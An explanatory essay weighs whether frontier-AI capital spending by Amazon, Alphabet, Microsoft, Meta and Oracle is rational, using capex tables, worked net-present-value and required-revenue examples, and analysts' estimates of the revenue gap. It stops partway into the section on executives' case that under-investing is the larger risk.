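# Is AI Investment Rational? The Case for Over-investment and the Case for Under-investment in Frontier AI

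## What is being spent, what is being earned, and what "rational" can mean

Training a large AI model and answering users' requests takes many thousands of specialized chips, and buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Accountants call spending on long-lived assets like these capital expenditure, or capex. Five American companies do most of this spending: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They are known as hyperscalers because they run very large data centers and rent out the computing power or use it themselves. Together they spent about $381 billion in 2025, and they expect to spend about twice as much in 2026.

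Revenue from AI is much smaller than the spending on it. Exponential View, the newsletter of the technology writer Azeem Azhar, estimates that customers outside China spent about $110 billion on generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or speech) in the year to June 2026. Azhar explained the estimate in an interview, Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. Some economists and analysts conclude from the gap that the companies are over-investing. Many of the companies answer that spending too little is the larger risk, and some economists consider the spending a sound bet on growth. They disagree partly because the figures measure different things and partly because people use "rational" in several senses.

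### Who pays whom

Azhar sorts the industry into four layers: applications, models, hosting and chips. Money moves down them in that order. Suppose a software firm subscribes to Cursor, an application that helps programmers write code. Cursor pays an AI lab for its customers' use of the lab's model. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop frontier models and sell access to them. The lab pays a hosting company, which may be a hyperscaler or a smaller specialist "neocloud" such as CoreWeave, for the machines that run the model. The hosting company buys chips, mostly from Nvidia, which pays TSMC to manufacture them. The hosting company also pays for memory, construction, cooling and power equipment. Some companies operate in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centers, develops models and sells applications.

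Adding up the revenue of every company in this chain counts the same money more than once. *The Shape of The AI Economy*, Business Engineer's newsletter summary of Exponential View's research, gives an example. A Cursor customer pays $100. Cursor passes about $60 of it to Anthropic or OpenAI, and the lab passes about $30 of that to a cloud company. The three companies correctly report revenue of $100, $60 and $30, which adds up to $190, although the customer spent only $100. Counting only what each company keeps gives the true total: $40 at Cursor, $30 at the lab and $30 at the cloud company.

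Azhar's $110 billion is a total with these overlaps removed. It is still an outsider's estimate, because the cloud companies do not break out their AI business consistently and the team had to build its own financial models of them. Dubach made a similar but cruder correction in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, subtracting $11 billion for overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI and $7 billion for overlap between Anthropic and the clouds of Amazon and Google. The $7 billion is Dubach's assumption, and no company has disclosed the number. Accounting differences complicate the totals further. You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number* that when a customer buys model access through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and OpenAI books only its own share.

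Capex enters the chain at the hosting layer, where it far exceeds the revenue coming from customers. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* compares the two for the first quarter of 2026. Customers paid about $30 billion, of which application companies kept $2.5 billion, model developers $5 billion and data-center operators $22.5 billion. In the same quarter Nvidia took in $81.6 billion for its chips and other chip designers about $15 billion, and the designers passed $22 billion on to TSMC. The roughly $100 billion spent on chips bought capacity that will work for years, so comparing it with one quarter's revenue is weaker evidence of over-investment than it first appears, and it tells us little about whether the spending is rational.

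The $30 billion figure also needs careful interpretation. The hosting company ends up with 30 cents of the customer's dollar in the Cursor example, while data-center operators end up with 75 cents in DeLong's figures. Much of the difference probably comes from training. Azhar's total includes what labs spend on cloud capacity to train new models, which they can pay for with investors' money. Some of the measured demand is therefore the AI industry's own investment rather than spending by people who use AI.

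Circular revenue, which comes from sales to a customer whose purchases the seller has helped finance, is a separate problem. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends heavily on Microsoft's Azure cloud. IDC (2026), a market research firm, concluded that such links do not mean the revenue is fabricated, but they make it hard to treat as evidence of outside demand. Removing double counting does not solve this, because an analyst can count a dollar once and still not know whether the customer would have spent it without the seller's help.

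### Capital expenditure since 2022

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled the five hyperscalers' capex from company filings, earnings releases and, for Microsoft's 2026 figure, analysts' compilations. The table gives their series in billions of dollars. For comparison, the last column gives the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, from You and Bye. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. For example, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sold $46.0 billion of services in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026), and Amazon (2026) multiplied that by four to report a run rate of $184 billion.

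| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | **Capex, five companies** | OpenAI and Anthropic, run rate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | **155** | – |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | **150** | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | **226** | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | **381** | 30 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | **755** | 105 (August) |
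| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | **1,090** | – |

Capex was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The labs' revenue grew much faster, more than fourfold in 2025, but from a tiny base. In dollars, capex grew more. Yearly capex rose by $155 billion between 2024 and 2025, while the labs' run rate rose by less than $24 billion. The same table can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one compares growth rates or dollar amounts.

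The capex forecasts for 2026 are already out of date. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tallies quarterly spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, put their combined guidance at $720–740 billion at the end of October. Amazon expects $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Adding the table's $65 billion for Oracle brings the total for five companies to about $785–805 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies. In the third quarter, the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier: Amazon $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. That took their spending for the year past $515 billion, so the guidance implies another $205–225 billion in the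 last quarter.

For 2027 the companies have offered only phrases. Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Outside estimates run from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, largely because forecasters count different companies:

- Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion likely for his four companies.
- Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the five largest American hyperscalers, against a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), an Arabic-language report.
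- S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, expects more than $1.3 trillion from six companies, the usual five and SpaceX, according to the Chinese-language report 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).
- The analysts TrendForce expect more than $1.5 trillion from nine companies, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Their list adds ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the American five, and their 2026 total is accordingly higher as well, at $957 billion.

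Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts 2025 capital spending at $416 billion, compared with Wachter and Wachter's $381 billion, but does not list the companies it includes. Its consensus forecast, one of the few that extend further ahead, rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030.

Even for the same companies, totals differ because the companies define capex differently. Meta (2026) includes principal payments on finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, while Amazon's figure in the table excludes such payments. The totals also include spending on things other than AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) noted in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. The $155 billion spent in 2022 went largely to ordinary cloud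 computing, warehouses and offices. Exponential View tried to separate AI from other spending. According to Business Engineer, it estimated 2026 capex at $848 billion for hyperscalers and neoclouds together, about $535 billion above the trend from before the AI boom.

In the other direction, the table's capex figures leave out some of what the companies and their partners have spent or committed to spend. Wachter and Wachter found another $38 billion of 2025 capex at xAI and four neoclouds that is not in the table. They also note that Oracle's figure excludes chips that its customers supply. Compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity over future years, do not appear as capex when a company signs them, but they mean that a company could not simply stop spending in 2027. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering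 inventory and energy as well as computing equipment, and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

### How much AI earns, and how to compare it with the spending

Estimates of AI revenue differ by a factor of forty. Gartner (2026), a research company, forecast that customers would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, up from $39 billion the year before. Two months earlier, Gartner (2026) had forecast $2.59 trillion for all AI spending in 2026. More than 45% of that total is infrastructure, the investment whose payoff is in question, so the total is not evidence that the investment pays. Exponential View's figures fall in between, at $110 billion for the year to June 2026 and $175 billion as a run rate based on June alone. The run rate is higher because revenue grew during the year. Run rates can mislead when growth stops, but so far booked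 sales have matched them, at least at Anthropic. Its run rate reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July, and it then booked $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

AI hardware also earns money in ways other than direct sales of AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, and that the leading labs together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. If Meta uses chips to choose advertisements better, the gain appears as advertising revenue rather than AI sales.

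Comparing a year's capex with the same year's revenue, as headlines tend to do, overstates the cost, because the equipment lasts longer than a year. Accountants instead use depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years in which they expect it to be useful. Alphabet assumes about six years for servers and networking equipment, which made up some 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and seven to 40 years for data centers. Spread evenly, the cost of a $60,000 server lowers Alphabet's reported profit by $10,000 a year for six years. Business Engineer reports a 2026 depreciation charge of about $111 billion on cumulative AI capex of around $1 trillion. That charge is fairer than capex to compare with this year's revenue, but it will climb for years even if capex stops growing, because most of the equipment is new.

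Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capex. According to Newsroom America, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. Amazon still reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the final quarter of that year. This is possible because annual profit deducts only one year's depreciation on the chips, while free cash flow deducts their full cost up front. Negative free cash flow means that a company must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, but not necessarily that it is losing money on AI.

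To decide whether an investment is worth making, neither measure is enough. Investors could put their money elsewhere, so a company owes them a yearly return, and the return that its shareholders and lenders demand is its cost of capital. Net present value takes this into account: it is the value today of an investment's expected future cash, less the investment's cost. If the cost of capital is 10%, then $110 a year from now is worth $100 today. In symbols, with $C_t$ for the cash expected in year $t$, $r$ for the cost of capital and $I$ for the cost,

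$$\text{NPV} = \sum_{t} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} - I$$

In a hypothetical example, a company pays $100 for servers that last six years and expects them to bring in $25 of cash a year after running costs. Discounted at 10% a year, that cash is worth $108.90 today, so the net present value is about $9. If the servers bring in only $20 a year, they return $120 in total, more than they cost, but the company still loses about $13 in present value. If they bring in $25 a year but customers arrive one year late, the cash is worth about $99, slightly less than the servers cost. If the servers wear out or become obsolete after four years, the loss is about $21. Most of the argument over AI investment is about how much cash it will bring in, how soon and for how long.

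Running the same calculation in reverse gives required revenue, the revenue an investment must earn to cover its running costs, the money invested and a normal return. Goldman Sachs, for example, estimates that the five companies need about $300 billion in annual revenue to break even.

### Three questions inside the word "rational"

The spending pays for the company if its net present value is positive. Shareholders already press managers on this. On an Alphabet earnings call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, how her team checks the return on invested capital when capex is doubling from around $90 billion to around $180 billion. Growth in cloud sales is relevant but does not by itself show a good return, since a company can always raise sales by spending enough.

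A company can invest wisely while its shares are too expensive for investors. A bubble, in the usual economic sense, is a period in which prices stand above what expected future earnings can justify. If the servers in the example above really are worth $109 to the company that paid $100 for them, the company chose well, but an investor who pays $150 for a claim on them will do badly. Shareholders can also buy cheaply into a company that is wasting its money. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to data centers. In October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, a loss of $500 billion in market value, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that investors worried about slowing growth in search, which rose 12% when analysts had expected 15%.

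People who call AI a bubble are often making only this claim about prices. In July 2026, the economics newsletter econjared's *Updating our AI bubble call* maintained that a bubble was more likely than not, although AI stocks had risen about 25% since the newsletter's earlier call. The investor Jeremy Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026) defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, with no reference to earnings. By that test, a technology can transform the economy while its shares are in a bubble, and the paper's subtitle allows for "Extreme Bubble, New Golden Era, or Both".

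Whether total investment is right for society depends on the social return, which is what an investment is worth to everyone, including the investor. The private return is what the investor alone earns. The two differ whenever users get more than they pay for. The newsletter Business Engineer cites a Stanford estimate that generative AI gives American consumers about $14 billion of surplus a month, against about $11 billion of measured revenue, and treats the $3 billion difference as the hidden benefit. If the estimate uses the economic definition of consumer surplus, value beyond the price, then the whole $14 billion is hidden benefit and revenue should not be subtracted from it.

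The company's and society's interests diverge most when prices fall. The same newsletter reports that the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $30 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) that year and about $0.10 in 2026. Users gained nearly all of that drop, while anyone still paying off hardware had to find many more customers. The private return can also exceed the social return. If an AI company wins business mainly by taking it from a rival, its shareholders gain much more than the economy does.

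### A sound decision and a good outcome

A company has to order chips and buildings years before it knows what customers will pay. Wachter and Wachter write this into their model. The company chooses its investment before it learns how productive AI will be in the next period, and it keeps investing until the expected return on the last dollar equals its cost of capital plus depreciation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return on the last dollar}] = r + \delta$$

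Here $\delta$ is the share of the equipment's value lost each year. The left side is an expectation, so a sound investment can still lose money. Suppose a $100 data center has a 40% chance of meeting strong demand, which would make its future cash worth $200 today, and a 60% chance of meeting weak demand, which would make it worth $50. The average is $110, so building it is sound, provided that the cost of capital already reflects the risk and the company can survive the bad case. The company will still probably lose half its money. If the chance of strong demand were 10%, the average would be $65 and building would be a mistake, even if demand turned out to be strong and the company got rich.

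Neither a wave of write-offs in 2028 nor a boom would show on its own whether the spending of 2026 was rational. That depends on whether the odds the companies assumed were reasonable given the evidence they had. This can be judged now, but outsiders rarely see those odds. Wachter and Wachter infer them from the spending itself, by assuming that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even in present value. Their method helps show what managers must believe, but it cannot test whether those beliefs are justified, because it assumes that the companies' judgment is good.

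Forecasts made in good faith have been both too high and too low. In September 2025 Azhar's team predicted less AI revenue for June 2026 than it later measured, mainly because Anthropic did better than expected. A cloud company that had sized its data centers to that forecast would have run short of capacity and turned customers away, even though its decision was reasonable.

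## The case that spending has outrun revenue

Economists and analysts who think the companies are over-investing usually calculate the required revenue and compare it with AI's current revenue or the revenue they expect. Several published results in September and October 2026, and most found a shortfall of hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. These results depend mainly on a few assumptions, which a small example makes easier to see.

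### How to calculate required revenue

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers: $60 billion on chips that last five years, and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. The cost of capital is 10% a year, and running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs take 30% of revenue.

The company can turn each purchase into an equal yearly payment, as a bank does with a mortgage. Over the asset's life, the payments must return its cost and also pay 10% a year on whatever part of the cost has not yet come back. For an asset that costs $I$, lasts $n$ years and must earn a return of $r$,

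$$\text{yearly charge} = I \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

For the chips, this comes to $15.8 billion a year. In the first year, $6 billion of that is the 10% return and $9.8 billion pays back part of the cost, leaving $50.2 billion outstanding. The fifth payment pays off the last of the balance. The buildings and power equipment cost two-thirds as much as the chips, but the company has 20 years to recover the money, so their charge is only $4.7 billion a year. The yearly capital charge for the whole project is about $20.5 billion.

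Running costs come out of revenue before investors receive anything. If they take 30%, the company keeps 70 cents of each dollar, so

$$\text{required revenue} = \frac{\$20.5\text{ billion}}{1-0.3} \approx \$29\text{ billion a year}$$

Each dollar of capex must bring in about 29 cents of revenue a year. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Required revenue per year |
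|---|---|
| No change | $29 billion |
| Investors get their money back but earn no return | $20 billion |
| Investors demand 15% instead of 10% | $35 billion |
| The data centers earn nothing in their first year and must catch up later | $37 billion |
| Running costs take 60% of revenue | $51 billion |
| Running costs take 75% of revenue | $82 billion |

A shorter chip life would also raise the figure sharply. Of the changes in the table, the share of revenue that goes to running costs matters most, and analysts disagree widely about it. The broker nabtrade (2026) calculated the revenue needed to earn a 12% return on $5.3 trillion of investment with an average life of eight years. Its capital charge is 20 cents a year per dollar invested, almost the same as in the example, but it assumes that companies keep only 40 cents of each dollar of revenue. The required revenue is therefore $2.7 trillion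 a year, compared with $1.5 trillion if companies kept 70 cents. Fortune (2025) reported a hedge fund's argument that assumed 25 cents. On that margin, covering $40 billion of yearly depreciation takes $160 billion of revenue, and earning a 20% return takes $480 billion.

Much of this disagreement is about whose revenue to count. A company that rents out machines pays mainly for electricity and upkeep. A company that sells an AI application must also pay for research, sales staff and a model, and the price of the model includes the rent on the machines. Required revenue for the same chips is therefore several times larger when measured in application sales than in data center rent. The economist Servaas Storm argues that the cost of running models will keep rising faster than revenue. If so, sales growth would never close the gap. Amazon's record operating margin in the third quarter of 2026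 is some evidence against his argument, at least for companies that own the machines.

The required return is less controversial. An investment should earn at least its cost of capital, though the investment firm LPL (2026) allows exceptions for investments that open a credible path to higher returns or have a strategic purpose. However, some analysts use "break even" to mean that investors get their money back, which takes $20 billion a year in the example, while others mean that investors also earn the cost of capital, which takes $29 billion a year.

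David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, popularized this kind of calculation in essays in 2023 and 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, he doubled Nvidia's revenue to estimate the full cost of the data centers, then doubled it again to allow for the margins of the companies that use them. The revenue needed came to $200 billion in 2023 and $600 billion in 2024, when it exceeded actual AI revenue by more than $500 billion. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has since risen from $6.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. But Nvidia's chip sales also grew, to $81.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at that pace Cahn's rule gives about $1.3 trillion. That is the revenue needed over the equipment's whole life, although people often compare it with a single year's sales. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*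 (2025) reports that Cahn made this explicit in his 2025 version, which estimates that the investment of 2023 and 2024 needs about $800 billion of AI sales over the life of the chips and data centers. Spread over five years, $1.3 trillion is about $260 billion a year.

### The estimates of autumn 2026

The Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, added up what Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had spent on AI since 2024. Goldman Sachs analysts led by Eric Sheridan studied the same six companies' capex for 2026 and 2027, and 赵 explains their calculation step by step in Chinese in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. Gartner (2026) and the consultancy Bain made estimates for the whole industry. Dina (2026) summarizes Bain's report in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*.

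| Estimate | Spending | Return or rule | Required revenue | Revenue for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings | $1.2 trillion since 2024, six companies | Cost of capital, or the return on the companies' existing business | $2.4–3.8 trillion over six years | $277 billion since 2024 |
| Goldman Sachs, as 赵 reports it | $1.73 trillion in 2026–27, six companies | 15% | $1.42 trillion over 2028–30 | $1.69 trillion of orders at three of the companies |
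| Gartner | $7.5 trillion in 2025–30, worldwide | 12% | $8.5 trillion through 2030 | At most $3.6 trillion through 2030 |
| Bain, as Dina reports it | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | Capex is 25% of revenue | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | $1.2–1.8 trillion a year from existing products |

The forecasters largely agree about spending. For 2026 to 2030, Bernstein and Cummings expect their six companies to spend $5.7 trillion, and Goldman's figures for the same six add up to $5.9 trillion. The forecasters disagree about how much revenue that spending requires and how soon the revenue will come.

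### Spending through 2027

Bernstein and Cummings use a discounted cash flow model to estimate how much revenue six companies would need to break even on a given amount of capex, discounting future revenue at each company's cost of capital. The companies generally expect chips to earn revenue for five to six years, so the revenue has to come soon. In the next year alone, the six companies would need $520–850 billion, which the economists estimate is three to four and a half times what the companies earned this year.

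Those multiples imply that the six companies earned roughly $180 billion from AI this year. The required $2.4 trillion over six years averages $400 billion a year, a little more than double that. At the example's 29 cents per dollar, $1.2 trillion of capex would need about $350 billion a year, so the low end of their range is not extreme.

Some versions of the result are more alarming than the figures support. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that the companies must triple or quadruple their AI revenue next year and every year for a decade. Tripling it every year for ten years would multiply it 59,000 times, and Bernstein and Cummings apply their multiple to next year only. They also write that AI revenue must rise 13 to 45 times in six years. This cannot mean annual revenue, because thirteen times $180 billion is $2.3 trillion, almost as much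 as they require for all six years together.

The same figures can support the companies' side. Goldman puts the six companies' AI capex from 2023 to 2025 at $633 billion. At 29 cents per dollar, that equipment needs about $186 billion in revenue a year, almost exactly what the six seem to have earned this year. The comparison slightly favors the companies, because equipment installed during 2026 produced some of the revenue. Still, it is consistent with a shift in investor opinion that Goldman's analysts describe in 智通财经's Chinese-language report *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026). They think investors now largely accept that the capex of 2023 to 2025 is earning good returns, in some cases better than expected, and are now debating the much larger sums that follow.

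Goldman's calculation for 2026 and 2027 shows how large they are. The $1.73 trillion consists of $1.21 trillion of computing equipment, which the analysts spread over five years, and $518 billion of land and buildings, which they spread over 15. They build up the yearly requirement from three items:

- Depreciation takes $276 billion.
- Profit before interest and tax must be about $164 billion. After tax that leaves $129.5 billion, or 15% of half the capex. (An asset that loses value evenly is worth, on average, half its cost over its life.)
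- Running costs, at $836 million a year for each gigawatt of data center capacity, add about $34 billion.

The revenue required is $465–476 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030. Goldman's $100 billion example would give a similar figure, $507 billion a year, but from different assumptions. Goldman uses a higher required return and writes off buildings faster, which raises the revenue needed, but puts running costs at only 7% of revenue, which lowers it. If running costs took 30%, Goldman's figures would require about $630 billion a year.

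The six would need $920 billion over the three years, or about $307 billion a year, for investors to get their money back. That is close to the $300 billion break-even figure from another Goldman analyst, Ryan Hammond, reported in 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). Current AI revenue is below that. But Peck reports that Goldman is more optimistic than Bernstein and Cummings that the companies will eventually earn a return.

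In mid-2026 the cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $1.69 trillion of signed orders that they had not yet fulfilled, 152% more than a year earlier. Goldman estimates that the three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15% return on their capex of 2026 and 2027. That is 59% of the orders overall, with 40% at Microsoft, 68% at Amazon and 78% at Alphabet. The orders are less reassuring than these percentages suggest, because some are for things other than cloud services, and a few AI labs that depend on investors' money placed many of them. The companies will also fulfill part of the orders before 2028 or with equipment bought before 2026, and that revenue doesn't count toward the $1 trillion.

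The other reason is price. Goldman's 15% return requires about $11.6 billion of revenue a year for each gigawatt. Morgan Stanley calculates returns of 25–50%, assuming $22.9 billion a year from renting out chips and $30.4 billion from selling access to models. Both banks conclude that the companies can reach the required revenue if prices stay near their current level. Goldman's calculation is more cautious because it assumes long-run prices well below today's.

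Goldman's calculation also excludes about $3 trillion of the companies' off-balance-sheet commitments and the return on a further $4.14 trillion of capex that the analysts expect from 2028 to 2030. The companies could therefore earn a good return on what they buy in 2026 and 2027 and still spend far too much afterwards.

### Plans to 2030

*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects nearly $1 trillion of AI capex worldwide in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, but Gartner forecasts $3.6 trillion at most. It warns that more than $3.5 trillion of the investment could be exposed to write-downs by then. Gartner does not expect a 12% return before the end of 2032, though it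 does not claim that the investment can never pay off.

The $4.9 trillion gap depends partly on the date at which Gartner stops counting. Required revenue exceeds the period's capex by only $1 trillion, so Gartner appears to count nearly the full price of equipment bought as late as 2030, although that equipment will keep earning well into the next decade. If owners had to cover only the yearly charges due by 2030, at 29 cents per dollar of capex, they would need roughly $4–6.5 trillion, depending on how soon new equipment starts to earn. This assumes that capex rises steadily toward $2 trillion a year. With $3.6 trillion of revenue, the shortfall would be less than $3 trillion.

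The other choice is the share of AI revenue to attribute to data centers. Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and attributes no more than 30% of it to data centers. The $3.6 trillion is 30% of $12 trillion, so it is consistent with Gartner's forecast only if the $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone. If data centers received 71% of that $12 trillion, they would earn the whole $8.5 trillion. In DeLong's figures, data center operators kept 75 cents of every dollar that customers spent on generative AI in early 2026. That share would be too high for Gartner's total, which includes many kinds of software and services that need little computing. But the 30% is also a forecast, and the conclusion is very sensitive to it.

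Bain uses a simpler method. It assumes that the AI industry's ratio of capex to revenue will settle at about 25%, the ratio among cloud companies. Capex of $1.5 trillion a year then implies revenue of $6 trillion. Bain's *Technology Report* of 2025 applied the same ratio to $500 billion of yearly capex and got $2 trillion. The required revenue tripled in a year only because the capex forecast did, so the increase is not evidence that AI became less profitable. Bain's ratio requires revenue of four times yearly capex. In the $100 billion example, a company that spent the same amount every year until its stock of equipment stopped growing would need only about 2.5 times. Part of the difference may be that a cloud company's revenue also pays for research and sales, which the example leaves out.

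Bain identifies possible sources for only part of the $6 trillion. It expects AI subscriptions and advertising to bring in $200–400 billion a year from consumers by 2031, and businesses to pay AI providers $1.0–1.4 trillion. That leaves at least $4.2 trillion. Of that, Bain attributes $100–200 billion or more to ad-supported chatbots that replace web search, $400 billion to self-driving vehicles and industrial automation, and $900 billion to robots and simulations, if they cut the cost of research and manufacturing by 10%. These add up to about $1.5 trillion, so about $2.7 trillion a year would have to come from products that do not exist yet. *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), Bain's own summary, concludes that higher productivity will not be enough to justify the investment.

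The gap means that companies are building for products nobody can yet describe, on equipment that mostly wears out within a few years. It does not prove that the spending is a mistake, because new technologies create products that nobody forecast. Other estimates of the revenue needed to justify similar sums are far lower. J.P. Morgan analysts cited in *After the AI Crash* (2026) think $650 billion a year would justify $5 trillion of investment. That is 13 cents per dollar, less than the 14 cents of depreciation alone in the example, so the estimate can hold only if the assets last much longer or part of the return comes from elsewhere.

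### Does the method compare the right things?

Critics object that these estimates compare spending on future capacity with revenue from past capacity. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that hyperscalers spend $12 on new capacity for every dollar they earn from AI. A gap of this kind appears in any fast-growing business, even a sound one. Suppose a company spends $50 billion, then $100 billion, then $200 billion over three years, and its equipment starts earning revenue the year after purchase. Every data center earns exactly the 29 cents a year per dollar of cost that investors require. In the third year, the equipment in use cost $150 billion and brings in $44 billion, while the company spends $200 billion on new equipment. The company therefore spends about $4.50 for each dollar it earns, although every investment earns the required return.

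The six companies are in a similar position to the company in the example. Their capex of roughly $800 billion this year is about 4.4 times the $180 billion in revenue that Bernstein and Cummings' figures imply. The company in the example, however, must more than double its revenue in the fourth year, to $103 billion, and the six companies need an even larger increase. Under the example's assumptions, the $633 billion they spent by 2025 and the $1.73 trillion they plan to spend over 2026 and 2027 require about $690 billion in revenue a year by 2028, nearly four times what they earn now.

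Critics reply that AI revenue has already grown at such rates. The labs' combined run rate rose three and a half times in the first eight months of 2026. Bernstein and Cummings doubt that this growth can continue, because businesses take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. Cummings nonetheless told Peck that there will eventually be "trillions of dollars of profits", but not as soon as the investments require. Goldman and the two economists disagree mainly about timing, which matters a great deal because chips last about five years.

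A second weakness is that an analyst must decide which revenue counts as AI revenue. With $575 billion of capex, Tunguz's ratio implies that the hyperscalers earn about $48 billion a year from AI, while Bernstein and Cummings' figures imply nearly four times as much. The companies' accounts do not show which figure is right. Zitron's sceptical essay *The AI Demand Bubble* complains that news outlets described the AI bets of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as paying off when cloud sales grew, although none of the three reported its AI revenue separately. The objection is fair, since ordinary cloud computing grows too, but leaving out all other cloud revenue would undercount AI revenue. According to S&P Global (2026), officials at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet say that customers who run AI in their clouds also buy more of their other services. Some of those extra sales are a return on AI investment,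 but outsiders cannot tell how many. Bernstein and Cummings point out that leaving out circular revenue would raise the requirement further.

A narrow count of revenue is least favorable to Meta, which earns most of its return through advertising. Goldman expects Meta to account for $309 billion of the $1.73 trillion, or 18%. The investment firm Activant Capital argues that Google and Meta are already earning more in their existing businesses by giving AI to billions of users, and that this almost immediately justifies their spending. Activant invests in technology companies, so it has reason to be optimistic. Higher advertising sales alone also do not show that the extra revenue exceeds the cost of the chips. But an estimate that leaves out the gain entirely will make Meta's spending look worse than it is.

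Required-revenue estimates also tend to omit benefits that never appear as revenue. If an AI model does work that a company would otherwise pay programmers or support staff to do, the company's profit rises without an increase in sales. Investment can also protect an existing business. If Google's AI answers stop people from moving to a rival chatbot, the return is the search revenue that Google keeps, which will not appear as growth in its accounts. LPL's exception for strategic investment applies to cases like this.

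Bernstein and Cummings' low figure for next year exceeds this year's revenue by about $340 billion, or about $240 billion of cash at the example's margin. By comparison, all of Amazon's operations, including its shops and its cloud, brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026. Savings and protected sales could not plausibly fill the whole gap in one year, but they do not need to, because AI revenue is also growing. They could still make a real difference to the result for Google or Meta. Protected sales are the hardest part to check, because nobody can observe the search revenue that Google would have lost without AI.

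## The case that spending too little is the larger risk

A required-revenue estimate shows how much a company stands to lose if it builds too much. Executives at the companies doing the spending reply that they would lose more by building too little. Their argument is about which loss would be larger, so it can hold even if analysts are probably right to expect a revenue shortfall.

### What the executives say

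In July 2024 an analyst asked whether Alphabet might end up with too much computing capacity. Chief executive Sundar Pichai answered that for Alphabet the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Fierce Network's *Is Google investing too much in data centers for AI?* also reports his reasoning that servers and data centers last a long time and are useful across Alphabet's businesses, so the company could work through a surplus, whereas failing to be "at the front" would do much more harm. Alphabet spent $13.2 billion on capex that quarter and almost four times as much in the third quarter of 2026.

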